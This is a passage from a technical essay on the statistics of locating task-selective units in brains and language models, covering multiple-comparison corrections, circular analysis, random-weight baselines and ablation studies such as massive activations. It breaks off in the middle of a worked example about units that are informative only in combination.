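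Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues found that over 95% of the brain showed changes in blood oxygen that followed the timing of the task. They conclude that ordinary maps show only a handful of active regions because of high noise and overly strict assumptions about the shape of a response, not because brain function is localized. The standard assumption is that activity rises when the task starts, stays up, and falls when it ends. The primary visual cortex behaved like this, but another visual area showed a small rise, then a sustained decrease, then a spike after the task had ended. An analysis that tests only for the standard shape would miss that area however many trials it used.

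Neuroskeptic describes two objections. Some neuroscientists suspected that the signals came from heartbeat, head movement or blinks, all of which could follow the timing of a task. Others thought the signals might be real but too small to matter. The evidence on the first objection favours a real response in at least much of the brain. When Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues grouped regions by the shape of their responses, the groups were symmetrical between the hemispheres, similar in different people and anatomically meaningful. The same researchers later used a stronger scanner and varied the task's difficulty, in a study summarized in the NIMH Data Archive's *View Cohort*. About 86% of grey matter became significantly active in the most complex task, and the active area grew with the task's demands and largely followed the contour of the grey matter. Head movement would be unlikely to produce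 signals that follow that contour so closely. But a harder task may also change heart rate, so the growth with difficulty is weaker evidence.

*Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes* also found significant changes in nearly all brain regions during simple tasks, including regions that researchers did not expect to play any role. The changes appeared even in white matter, which consists mostly of the fibres that connect brain regions, but they were strongest in the regions traditionally linked to each task. The regions it examined at rest showed no such changes at the frequency of the task, so the analysis does not find them automatically.

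Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues are right that a blank area on an activation map is poor evidence that nothing happened there, but their results don't show that function is spread over the whole brain. A response that takes 500 trials to detect could have little effect on the task, or it could be important but variable. More averaging of the same recordings can't distinguish these possibilities.

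Language model activations contain no heartbeat or scanner noise, so detecting a weak response doesn't take 500 repetitions. Small differences should be even more widespread than in the brain, because changing a few tokens at least slightly changes nearly every coordinate of the residual stream at later tokens. The true difference between two conditions is probably not exactly zero for most units, so with enough varied inputs, a researcher could find statistically significant differences in almost the whole network.

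The list of the top 1% looks sparse because its length is fixed in advance, whether the task engages a hundred units or half the network. An ordinary brain map looks sparse for a different reason. If the effect sizes in a model followed a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the top 1% would start at an effect size of 0.7. For every unit on the list, almost four others would have effect sizes between 0.5 and 0.7, and there would be no clear gap between the last unit selected and the first one left out. A graph of all the effect sizes would show whether the cut-off falls at a natural gap or at an arbitrary point.

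The point about strict assumptions also applies to language models. A signed contrast favours units whose average activation is higher in the target condition, so it ranks C and the bell-shaped number neurons too low, for the same reason that the standard brain analysis misses a region that rises, falls and spikes. A unit with a sustained decrease, the most common response in the later brain study, would be at the bottom of a list sorted by signed t.

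## Chance findings and testing on the data used for selection

LLaMA-3-8B has 131,072 units, and a localizer computes a t-value for each. With so many comparisons, some values will be large by chance. The model adds no noise of its own, so this chance variation comes from the choice of inputs. The 100 hard sums that a researcher happened to draw may raise a unit's average activation more than another 100 would.

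If none of the 131,072 units truly differs between the two conditions, testing each one at the 5% level would be expected to produce about 6,550 false hits (0.05 × 131,072). At the 0.1% level there would still be about 131. The units are correlated because each layer's output contains the previous layer's output. This doesn't change the expected number of false hits, but it makes them cluster. If the same coordinate ranks highly in five neighbouring layers, that may be one chance result rather than five separate findings.

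### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett, Baird and colleagues demonstrated the problem by scanning a dead Atlantic salmon, in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed the fish 48 photographs of people in social situations, in blocks of four with rests in between, and asked it which emotion each person must have been feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, using a threshold of p < 0.001 and ignoring any cluster of fewer than three voxels. They found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

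About 130 of the roughly 130,000 voxels in a typical scan would pass this threshold by chance, even though it sounds strict. Many researchers relied on similar thresholds. Bennett and colleagues found that 26% of the brain-imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not corrected for the number of tests. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 researchers had not done so.

Two corrections are common. One limits the chance of getting at least one false hit, called the family-wise error rate. Its simplest form, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 131,072 units, p would have to be below 0.05/131,072, or about 0.0000004.

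The other correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of false hits among all the hits. The standard method sorts the units by p, smallest first, and finds the last unit whose p is at most 0.05 × (its rank)/131,072. It keeps that unit and every unit before it. If the list ends at rank 1,000, the cut-off is p = 0.00038. Chance would produce at most about 50 hits below that level, which is 5% of the list.

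Under either correction, the salmon had no active voxels, even when Bennett and colleagues relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

The Bonferroni correction makes real differences harder to detect, especially with few inputs. With 240 inputs per condition, as in the language localizer, a unit of LLaMA-3-8B needs a t of about 5.2 to be significant, or an effect size of 0.47. With ten stories per condition, as in the theory of mind localizer, it needs a t of about 7.8, or an effect size of 3.5, which few units are likely to reach. Shuffling the condition labels many times and recording the largest t each time gives a lower threshold, because it accounts for correlations between units.

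### A list of fixed length

A rule that keeps the top 1% of units doesn't require them to pass a fixed threshold. If no unit in LLaMA-3-8B truly differed between conditions, the rule would still return 1,310 units. With many inputs, their t values would range from about 2.3 to about 4.4, with an average of 2.7. Each unit would look significant if tested alone, but none would survive the Bonferroni correction.

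*On Emergent Social World Models* applied eight localizers to 20 models and shows how much the number of significant units can vary. With one localizer, a conjunction of contrasts about beliefs and about what speakers intend to communicate, fewer than 1% of a model's units were often significantly active. In those cases, selecting a fixed 1% of units would have included some that failed the test.

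Adding a corrected threshold to the rule would remove units whose differences are probably due to chance, but it wouldn't show that the remaining units are specialized, because with enough inputs even tiny differences pass the threshold.

A researcher can also check a fixed-length list by making it twice from separate inputs, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did. Their two lists overlapped far more than chance could explain. *On Emergent Social World Models* used a similar check, with ten rounds of selecting units on 90% of the stimuli and testing them on the other 10%. Three of the localizers gave a significant result in at least nine rounds, while the conjunctions did so in only five to seven.

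### Why selected units look better than they are

Even if every unit on a list truly differs between the conditions, the measured differences are probably exaggerated, because chance variation that helps a unit reach the top of the list also inflates its measured difference on the same inputs. The same problem occurs when researchers select brain regions this way. Kriegeskorte and colleagues called it *circular analysis*, or "double dipping", in a 2009 paper on systems neuroscience.

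The size of the exaggeration depends on how much the units really differ and on the number of inputs. This table gives the average effect size of the top 1% of units in two invented networks, one in which no unit truly differs and one in which the true effect sizes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3.

| Inputs per condition | No true differences: same inputs | No true differences: new inputs | True differences: same inputs | True differences: new inputs |
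|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.19 | 0 | 1.44 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 240 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The calculation assumes normally distributed errors and a known spread across inputs. With ten inputs per condition, the two networks look much alike on the inputs used for selection. But most of the apparent effect in the second network is due to chance, and it would shrink by more than two thirds if measured on new inputs. With 240 inputs per condition, it would shrink by less than a tenth.

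Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove this exaggeration and can make it worse for weak effects. With 100 inputs per condition, a unit in a network the size of LLaMA-3-8B passes the Bonferroni correction only if its measured effect size is at least about 0.74. A unit with a true effect size of 0.3 can therefore pass only if its measured effect size is more than twice the true one.

Measuring the selected units on new inputs removes the bias that comes from testing them on the data used to select them. Bennett and colleagues point out that a researcher who does this can use a more lenient threshold for selection, because the later test doesn't depend on that threshold. This is a good defence of the top-1% rule in a localizer, provided the researcher treats the selected units as candidates.

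Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for single neurons selective for a concept, such as Paris, and measured selectivity with d′, an effect size. In a representative model, d′ fell from about 6 on the data used to select the neurons to about 2 on held-out data. A d′ of 2 is still large. If the activations were normally distributed, then about 92% of the time a random sentence about the concept would activate the neuron more than a random other sentence would.

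But for several concepts, the held-out selectivity was lower than the selectivity Wu, Zhao and Chen found for *pseudo-concepts*, presumably arbitrary groups of sentences treated as if they shared a concept. For those concepts there is no good evidence of a selective neuron. Small samples may be part of the reason. The study used only about three to eight sentences per concept to build its steering directions, and if the search for neurons used sets of that size, we should expect a large drop.

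Selected neurons sometimes do better on new data. Across the 17 models, the activation of each model's best number neuron had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.98 with the size of numbers not used to select it, far above chance. So the same kind of model can contain neurons that reliably track the size of a number and apparent concept neurons whose selectivity disappears on new data.

### Networks with random weights

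Corrections and held-out inputs account for chance in the choice of inputs, but they don't show whether a difference is related to what the network learned. To test that, researchers can repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Whatever the analysis finds there can't be a learned mechanism.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialized BERT, an older language model from Google, and averaged its activations over the tokens of each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer were correlated with the sentiment of the review (positive or negative). Several correlations had p < 0.05. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

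The correlations are chance findings from running many tests, like the apparent brain activity in the original dead salmon study. Méloux and colleagues deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and they don't expect the correlations to survive if one does. The probe is a harder case, because an effect can be well above chance and still be no larger than in a random network.

They therefore propose comparing the trained network with many random ones. The researcher chooses a score, such as the probe's accuracy, computes it for the trained network and for B random networks, and counts how many random networks score at least as well. The p-value is

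p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If three of them match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough for a p just below 0.05, provided none of them matches the trained network.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three kinds of probe:

- For **sentiment**, they used 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. The later layers did show an upward trend.
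- For **parts of speech**, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers of BERT beat the random versions. The effect sizes were much smaller than in a comparison with always guessing the most common label.
- For the **coordinates of places**, they used Pythia-160M, a small language model. Part of the geography was available even in random versions, but by its final layers the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above them.

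Some results can therefore pass the test. It also differs from shuffling the labels. When Wu, Zhao and Chen predicted city coordinates from activations, shuffling the coordinates reduced the accuracy to about zero in all 17 models. This shows that the activations contain real information about geography, but a network with random weights could also pass the shuffling test if the city names carried some of that information.

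All three experiments used probes, but the test works just as well for a localizer. The researcher could select the top 1% of units separately in each network, including the random ones, and use their average effect size on held-out inputs as the score.

### A language localizer in an untrained network

A few months before their study of the language network in trained models, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the same localizer to untrained models. In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, they kept the 4,096 units with the highest positive t-values. Their main model passed random token vectors twice through the same normalization and attention steps, all with random weights.

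They then recorded the selected units' responses to new inputs from the four conditions of the later study: sentences, word lists, nonsense sentences and lists of non-words. The pattern of responses resembled that of the human language network, highest for sentences and lowest for non-words. An untrained GPT2-XL gave a similar result. Randomly chosen units in the untrained networks did not show the pattern.

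Across the four conditions, the selected units in the trained models respond most to sentences, but an untrained network can produce the same pattern, so this pattern isn't evidence that the models have learned to process language. The weaker responses to equations and computer code may be better evidence, but only if an untrained network doesn't produce them too.

The explanation probably starts with tokenization, which often splits non-words into fragments, so the two conditions contain different tokens before the network processes them. When AlKhamissi and colleagues instead treated every word as a single token, the pattern no longer resembled the brain's.

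Random weights can turn such a difference into a selective unit. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each unit assigns every token a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outputs the average over the 12 tokens of an input. Among 131,072 units, about 180 will by chance give the token "the" a value of 3 or more. If "the" makes up a tenth of the tokens in sentences and never appears in non-word strings, a unit that gives it a value of 3 will average about 0.3 on sentences and 0 on non-words. With 240 inputs per condition, the t-statistic for the difference between conditions will be about 10.

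This unit easily passes the Bonferroni correction. It also passes a test on held-out sentences, because they contain "the" as well, and it would be selected in both halves if the researcher split the inputs. The difference in its activation comes from the chance values of the weights, which don't change with the inputs. Only a comparison with other random networks would show that such units are expected.

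(The example doesn't explain why scrambled sentences produce a weaker response than intact ones, since both contain the same words. One possibility is that they end differently, which could matter because the researchers recorded at the last token.)

### What a random network is evidence of

The difference between sentences and non-words in an untrained network is real, and AlKhamissi and colleagues treat it as something useful that the architecture provides. They froze the untrained network, added one trained layer, and measured perplexity on new text, where lower is better. Perplexity was 60.3 when the trained layer received the raw token vectors, 30.5 when it received the untrained network's final output, and 22.2 when it received the selected units. So an untrained network can transform its input in a way that helps a later layer predict text. But the experiment doesn't show that the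 localizer found especially useful units, because it didn't include a comparison with the same number of randomly chosen units.

For the same reason, a trained unit that does no better than its random counterparts may still matter. Méloux and colleagues warn that their result on parts of speech doesn't mean the other layers of BERT lack part-of-speech information. Much of this information is already in the token vectors before the first layer, and a trained network could use it from there.

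A unit's function can't be inferred directly from its responses. The units of a random network can respond differently to sentences and non-words, reliably and by a large margin, but none of them can be necessary for a language task, because the network can't perform any.

A localizer can also measure differences between trained and untrained networks. In the trained GPT2-XL, the top 16 units were enough to produce the brain-like pattern, while the untrained version needed a large number. Most of the selected units in trained models were in the last layers, whereas those in untrained models were scattered with little apparent structure. These differences are better evidence of learning than the pattern itself, because training changed them.

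Comparison with a random network is still a weak test, because we already know that training changes how a model processes text. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* similarly argues that brain researchers often test a new hypothesis against a weak alternative that omits known facts, so the new hypothesis almost always wins. For a language localizer, the known facts include word frequency, the number of tokens and how predictable the text is. A trained model tracks all of these far better than a random one, so its units could pass the test because of any of them.

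Méloux and colleagues list several other comparisons, many of which take little computation. Randomizing a single layer tests whether the result depends on what that layer learned. A partly trained copy of the model can show when during training the units became selective. Randomly rotating a layer's output keeps all the information in the layer but mixes its coordinates. If the top 1% of the mixed coordinates are as selective as the top 1% of the original ones, there is little reason to think the original units are special.

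## Whether the components that respond are the ones the task needs

A unit can respond far more strongly than its counterparts in a random network and still be useless for the task. Its response depends on the input it gets from earlier parts of the network, but whether the task needs the unit depends on how later parts use its output. Recordings measure only the response, so testing whether the unit is needed requires ablating it.

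### Response without need, and need without response

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates and a neuron adds multiples of the vector (1, 0) to it. A later unit that weights the coordinates by (0, 1) receives nothing from this neuron, however active it is. If every later unit gives the first coordinate zero weight, removing the neuron can change the output only through normalization, even if the neuron has a t of 50. Components D and E in the invented network are like this. In a real model, later layers are more likely to give a neuron's output a small weight, or to get the same information from several places, than to give it no weight at all.

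The opposite case is a component that the network needs at a constant level. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few coordinates of the residual stream take very large values at a few tokens, usually including the first. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600, while the median size was 0.2. The largest value varied little between texts, averaging 2,557 over 100 texts with a standard deviation of 141.

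When Sun and colleagues set the massive values to zero at the layer where they first appear, changing at most four numbers per text, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. Replacing the massive values with their averages left accuracy at 68.94%, so the model needs these values to be present but doesn't need them to vary.

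The reason seems to be that, in the layers after the massive values appear, most attention goes to the tokens that have them. Those tokens contribute almost the same vector whatever the text is, and the rest of the model depends on this constant. Because it supports the model's processing in general rather than the calculations for a particular task, a contrast between two tasks would not be expected to reveal it.

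Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text, where lower is better:

| Model | Intact | Massive values set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
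| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Zeroing the values ruins some models and barely affects others, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models it would ruin. Replacing the values with their averages did almost no harm to any of the models, even though the averages were computed on a different collection of text.

Researchers knew before large language models that the components that respond to something are not always the ones a task needs. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues studied networks that classify images, in which some units respond mostly to one class, such as cats. They found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much removing it hurt the network's accuracy. This result is weaker than it seems, because overall accuracy can hide a large loss on one class. If a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes and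 loses the ability to recognize cats, its accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Testing the arithmetic and theory of mind localizers

Jamaa and colleagues tested directly whether localizers find the units that a model needs. They used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models (which also accept images), with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They ran the theory of mind localizer, with ten stories per condition, and the arithmetic localizer, with 100 problems per condition. In each model, they set 1% of the units to zero, choosing those with the highest t, those with the lowest t, or a random set.

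They then tested the models on roughly 1,560 questions about characters' beliefs, from three collections, and on 4,914 mathematics questions. The vision-language models also answered questions about images. All the tests were multiple-choice, and the models answered each question with a single letter.

Removing the units with the lowest t sometimes reduced performance more than removing those with the highest t. If the localizers had worked as intended, removing the units with the highest t should have reduced it most, especially on the matching task. Removing the arithmetic units also often reduced performance on theory of mind more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that these results cast doubt on whether contrasts find causally relevant units.

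The first result is less surprising than it sounds. Jamaa and colleagues rank units by signed t, so the bottom 1% do respond, even though the paper calls them "low-activation" units. For the arithmetic localizer, these units respond more to easy sums than to hard ones, and there is no reason to expect that a model can do mathematics without them.

The sign is also arbitrary for the units in this study, which are coordinates of the residual stream. In most current models, one could reverse a coordinate's sign by adjusting the weights that write to it and read from it, without changing the model's behavior. A unit at the top of the list would then move to the bottom. So we should expect the bottom units to matter about as much as the top ones, and if both did more harm than random units, that would be evidence for a link between response and need. The comparison with random units is more informative,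 and there too the top units did not reliably do the most harm.

The second result is more of a problem for the localizers, but it has at least two explanations that don't count against contrasts in general. One is that the arithmetic localizer is supposed to find a counterpart of the multiple demand network, which is not specific to arithmetic, so removing it should also harm reasoning about beliefs. The other is that the theory-of-mind list may be closer to a random sample than the arithmetic list is, because with only ten stories per condition, chance has a large influence on which units rank highest. In that case, removing the arithmetic units could do more harm simply because fewer of them were selected by chance.

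The tests may have blurred the difference further, because both kinds require the model to connect its answer to the right letter, and removing units it needs for this would lower both scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these two localizers, with these stimuli, are unreliable guides to what a model needs, but much weaker evidence about contrasts with more and better-matched inputs.

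*On Emergent Social World Models* improved on both the stimuli and the control. It used GPT-5 to write 100 new stories for each condition, 1,400 in all, based on material from brain research. It ranked units by the absolute value of t, so that strong responses in either direction counted. Its control group was an equal number of units with t closest to zero, which really are the least responsive. It then set each group to zero in 20 models.

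Removing the selected units lowered performance on theory of mind by an estimated 0.25, with a 95% credible interval from 0.14 to 0.35. If the estimates are in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, 0.25 is about 6 percentage points at an accuracy of 60%. Removing the selected units lowered performance by only 0.06 more than removing the control units did, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.11. So removing the control units, which hardly responded to the contrast, did about three quarters as much harm.

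The advantage over the control units was not consistent either. It came mainly from three of the eight localizers, two based on a set of stories about beliefs and one on stories about economic games. Removing units found by localizers of this kind also damaged the ability to track objects and their locations about as much as it damaged theory of mind. This may mean that theory of mind depends on keeping track of things, which is plausible, but it makes "theory-of-mind units" a doubtful name. General language tests showed no credible decrease, but the estimate was 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35, so the true loss could have been as large as the loss on theory of mind.

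With more stimuli and a suitable control, responsive units seem to matter slightly more to the task than unresponsive ones. The effect is small enough that a study of one or two models could easily miss it.

### The outlier objection

Setting AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units to zero did far more harm than doing the same to random units. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle propose an explanation unrelated to language. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and models are so sensitive to these outliers that storing their values imprecisely can severely impair performance. If a contrast tends to select outliers because of their size, setting the selected units to zero will badly damage the model whatever the contrast was about.

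This argument works for the plain contrast. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies the difference between its averages by 20, so the unit rises in the ranking. But the language localizer ranks units by t, which stays the same because the standard error is multiplied by 20 as well. The argument applies to the localizer only if the outliers also differ consistently between the conditions.

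The components that respond might be the ones the task needs, but a slight shift in a nearly constant activation can also produce a large t statistic. In LLaMA-2-13B, Sun and colleagues found a massive activation that averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. If its average differed by 1% in another condition, the effect size would be about 0.9, and with 240 inputs per condition the absolute value of t would be almost 10.

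Averaging over tokens makes such a difference more likely. In this model the massive values occur only at the first token. If a unit's value there is −1,277.5 and near zero elsewhere, the unit's average is about −64 over an input of 20 tokens and −51 over an input of 25. Any consistent difference in length between the two conditions would therefore give this unit a large t. This could affect the arithmetic and theory of mind localizers, which average over tokens. The language localizer reads only the last of 12 tokens, so it wouldn't record a massive value at the first token.

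But outliers could still affect the language localizer in two other ways. In some models, massive values also occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of", which appear in sentences but not in strings of non-words. Other coordinates are fairly large at many tokens rather than enormous at a few. Sun and colleagues counted 10 of these in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

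Existing results give some support to each side. Removing only 46 units lowered Gemma-2B's score on language tests by 24 points, a collapse like the one that removing a few outliers would cause. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' control with arbitrary labels is evidence against outliers filling the list whatever the contrast, but it can't rule out outliers whose activation differs between the conditions.

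A better control would match units by activation size. For each selected unit, the researcher would choose another unit from the same layer whose activations have a similar average size and spread but whose t is near zero, then remove these matched units instead. If removing them did as much harm as removing the selected units, the harm would come from removing large activations. If it did much less harm, the objection that activation size explains the result would fail.

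Random units are a poor substitute because outliers are rare. In LLaMA-2-7B, the massive activations occupy two coordinates in each of 29 layers, or 58 of 131,072 units. A random 1% of units has a 44% chance of including at least one of the 58. Most random sets in AlKhamissi and colleagues' study did little damage, so losing one of these units in a middle layer may often be harmless. But a few random draws could give very different results. An unlucky draw might explain why, in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, removing random units did much more harm than removing the theory-of-mind units.

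### Twenty-eight neurons

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) contains some of the best evidence that comparing activation between conditions can identify neurons that a model needs. The researchers wanted to choose training text for new models by finding documents that strongly activate the same neurons as examples of a target task. To check that these neurons matter, they removed some of them from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model.

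The researchers gave each neuron an impact score, the absolute value of its output before gating. They averaged the scores over 10,000 examples from HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and over 10,000 random inputs. They then selected the 28 neurons whose average impact differed most between HellaSwag and the random inputs, and the 28 with the highest average impact. For comparison, they also chose 28 neurons at random, one per layer. The heading above the results gives the number as 25. Each group was about 0.006% of the neurons they counted in the model.

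Setting the 28 neurons with large differences to zero lowered the average score on six tests by 17.8 points, from 60.6% to 42.8%. Removing the neurons with high average impact lowered it by 0.3 points, and removing random neurons lowered it by 0.1. In another experiment, removing 20 high-impact neurons from every layer lowered the average by 23.5 points. Removing the 28 neurons chosen by difference lowered it by three quarters as much, with only a twentieth as many neurons removed.

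This result supports using contrasts, because a neuron's difference between conditions predicted the damage much better than its usual level of activity did. It also counts against a simple version of the outlier objection. The impact difference is a plain difference, without a standard error, so it should favour neurons with large outputs. But if large outputs alone made a neuron important, removing the group with the highest average impact should also have been disastrous.

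Removing the neurons with high average impact may have been harmless because the impact score ignores the gate. Each neuron in Qwen3 has a gate, and the score measures only the quantity that the gate multiplies. If this quantity is 50 but the gate is almost zero, the neuron has a high impact score and adds almost nothing to the residual stream. But the size of the score can still matter. When the researchers removed neurons in large groups, removing those with the highest impact in each layer changed the model's loss 159 times as much as removing those in the middle of the ranking.

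The damage extended to tasks other than the one the contrast was about. The last column of this table gives the loss as a share of the intact model's margin above guessing.

| Test | Intact | Without the 28 neurons | Loss (points) | Share of score above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.3% | 2.0% | 34.3 | 94% |
| MMLU | 45.9% | 32.0% | 13.9 | 67% |
| XStoryCloze | 72.4% | 60.5% | 11.9 | 53% |
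| XWinograd | 86.5% | 68.6% | 17.9 | 49% |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.7% | 40.9% | 14.8 | 48% |
| HellaSwag | 66.9% | 52.9% | 14.0 | 33% |

The researchers chose the neurons by comparing HellaSwag with random inputs, yet performance on HellaSwag worsened least by this measure. Performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, worsened most. The tests differ in difficulty and format, so the exact order may not mean much, but the neurons are clearly not specific to HellaSwag. The random inputs may have differed from HellaSwag in subject, style, length and format, and neurons that respond to any of these could be important for many tasks.

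The experiment also contrasts different things from the localizer studies, its impact scores ignore sign, and its components are neurons rather than coordinates of the residual stream. It supports the idea that activation differences are informative, but it doesn't show that ranking components by signed t is valid.

A more direct improvement is to combine the response of a component with an estimate of how much the rest of the network uses it. Han and colleagues do this by multiplying two numbers for each neuron:

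score = (activation on one version of a problem − activation on another version) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes with small changes in the neuron's activation. Component D changes by −2 between conditions, but its gradient is zero because the answer doesn't depend on it, so its score is zero. Using this method, Han and colleagues found neurons whose removal lowered accuracy on other social-reasoning tasks by 7.9%, compared with 2.0% on tasks of other kinds. Their models were larger than most of those in the localizer studies and their tasks were different, so the comparison with those studies is loose. But the finding suggests that the weak results for theory of mind localizers don't mean that models lack such neurons.

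The score still misses components that the task needs at a constant level. Their activation is the same on both versions, so their score is zero however large the gradient is.

### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation has its own limits, and one of them is that the result depends on the replacement value. As the massive activations show, a component can be indispensable by one measure and irrelevant by another. These are the average changes on target inputs when a researcher replaces the activations of four of the invented components:

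| Component | Contrast | Replaced with zero | Replaced with average over both conditions | Replaced with control average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −4 | −1.5 | −3 |
| C | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −2 | +4 | +1 | +2 |

Replacing an activation with zero removes everything the component contributes, including any constant part. It therefore changes component A the most, although A's contrast is zero. Replacing the activation with its control average removes exactly the contrast, so this is the natural choice for testing whether the difference used to select a component is what matters. The choice of replacement can change the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting the English neurons to zero did almost no damage, but setting them to their average in other languages did a great deal.

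A component's activation can change between conditions even when its average stays the same. C is 4 on half of the target inputs and 0 on the other half, and replacing it with its average of 2 destroys the information it carries. Replacing A with its average shows whether the answer depends on A's small variations around 9. If the answer depends only on A being near 9, this replacement will do no harm, and only zeroing A will reveal the dependence.

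Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle object to zeroing a component because its value may rarely be zero, so the later layers receive an input that never occurred in training. The resulting errors might reveal little about what the component normally does. Normalization makes this problem worse. At the first token in LLaMA-2-7B, two massive values give the vector a length of about 3,000. Without them, its length would be about 13 if the other 4,094 coordinates were all of the median size, 0.2. Each of those coordinates would then be more than 200 times as large after normalization as it was with the massive values present. Some of the damage from removing an outlier probably comes from this change to the other coordinates.

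Averages are safer, but they can also be values that the component never takes. On target inputs, for example, C is never 2. Replacing the activation with its value on another real input avoids this problem for that component, but its combination with the other components' activations may still be one that the model never produces. Researchers also have to choose the other input, which raises the same difficulties as choosing a control condition.

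Researchers can address this by trying more than one replacement for a component's activation. If replacing it with zero severely damages performance but replacing it with its average does no damage, the model needs a constant value from the component. If both replacements do damage, and so does the average from the control condition, there is good reason to think that the model uses the variation the contrast detected.

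### When other components take over

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because other components may do its work when it's missing. Suppose that P and Q both output 5 when a sentence calls for the name "Anna", and that a later unit uses whichever output is larger. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the model fail. A researcher who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters, despite their large contrasts.

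Backup components may also stay mostly inactive until the main ones fail. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. They found attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When they removed these heads, other heads did much of the copying instead. In such a case, a contrast in the intact model could miss the backup heads, and an ablation could understate the importance of the main ones.

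There are two ways to test whether components compensate for each other's removal. One is to remove them in groups as well as singly. If they replace each other, removing them together will do more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The other is to remove one component while holding all later components at their original activations, which prevents them from compensating and shows what the removed component contributes directly. But this also blocks any effect the component normally has through those later components.

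Compensation is even easier if the model continues to learn after the ablation. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models, with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters excluding token embeddings, and looked for neurons that distinguish the roles in a sentence, such as who did something (the agent), when and where. They set the selected neurons' weights to zero, trained the model further to answer questions about these roles, and compared its score with that of a model that had kept the neurons. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, on questions about the role the neurons were selected for.

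| Neurons removed | Smallest model | Second smallest | Second largest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Location | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manner | +3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +3.8 |

Removing the location neurons had no effect, and removing the agent neurons from the largest model improved its answers about agents. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that larger models have redundant or interfering representations of agents. They also describe the time neurons as important in models of every size.

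Most of these numbers are weak evidence, because they come from single training runs and the scores were low to begin with. The published shares of each role are consistent with a test set of 500 questions, 41 of them about time, so a change of 2.4 points would be a single question. The improvement for agents is larger, equivalent to about 15 of 104 questions, and experiments on GPT-2 and another family of models, with five runs each, showed a similar weakening of the effect with size. So it is reasonable to believe that neurons can be selective for agents without being necessary for finding them. But the remaining neurons may have learned during the further training to do what the missing ones did, so the experiment doesn't show that the missing neurons were unnecessary in the original model.

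Performance can collapse when a researcher ablates only some of the components that a task needs, so the collapse doesn't reveal what else is necessary. To find out whether a set of components is *sufficient*, the researcher has to keep the set and ablate everything outside it. If a contrast selects 1% of the units, those units might be clearly necessary but unable to perform the task at all on their own.

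## Patterns across many components

Even researchers who ablate units in groups usually choose the group by testing each unit on its own. This misses units whose activations are informative only in combination.

Suppose unit X averages 1 higher in the target condition than in the control condition, and unit Y averages 1 lower. Both also vary between inputs for a reason unrelated to the task, such as the subject of the text. This shared variation moves both units up or down together by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 5. Each unit varies on its own as well, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

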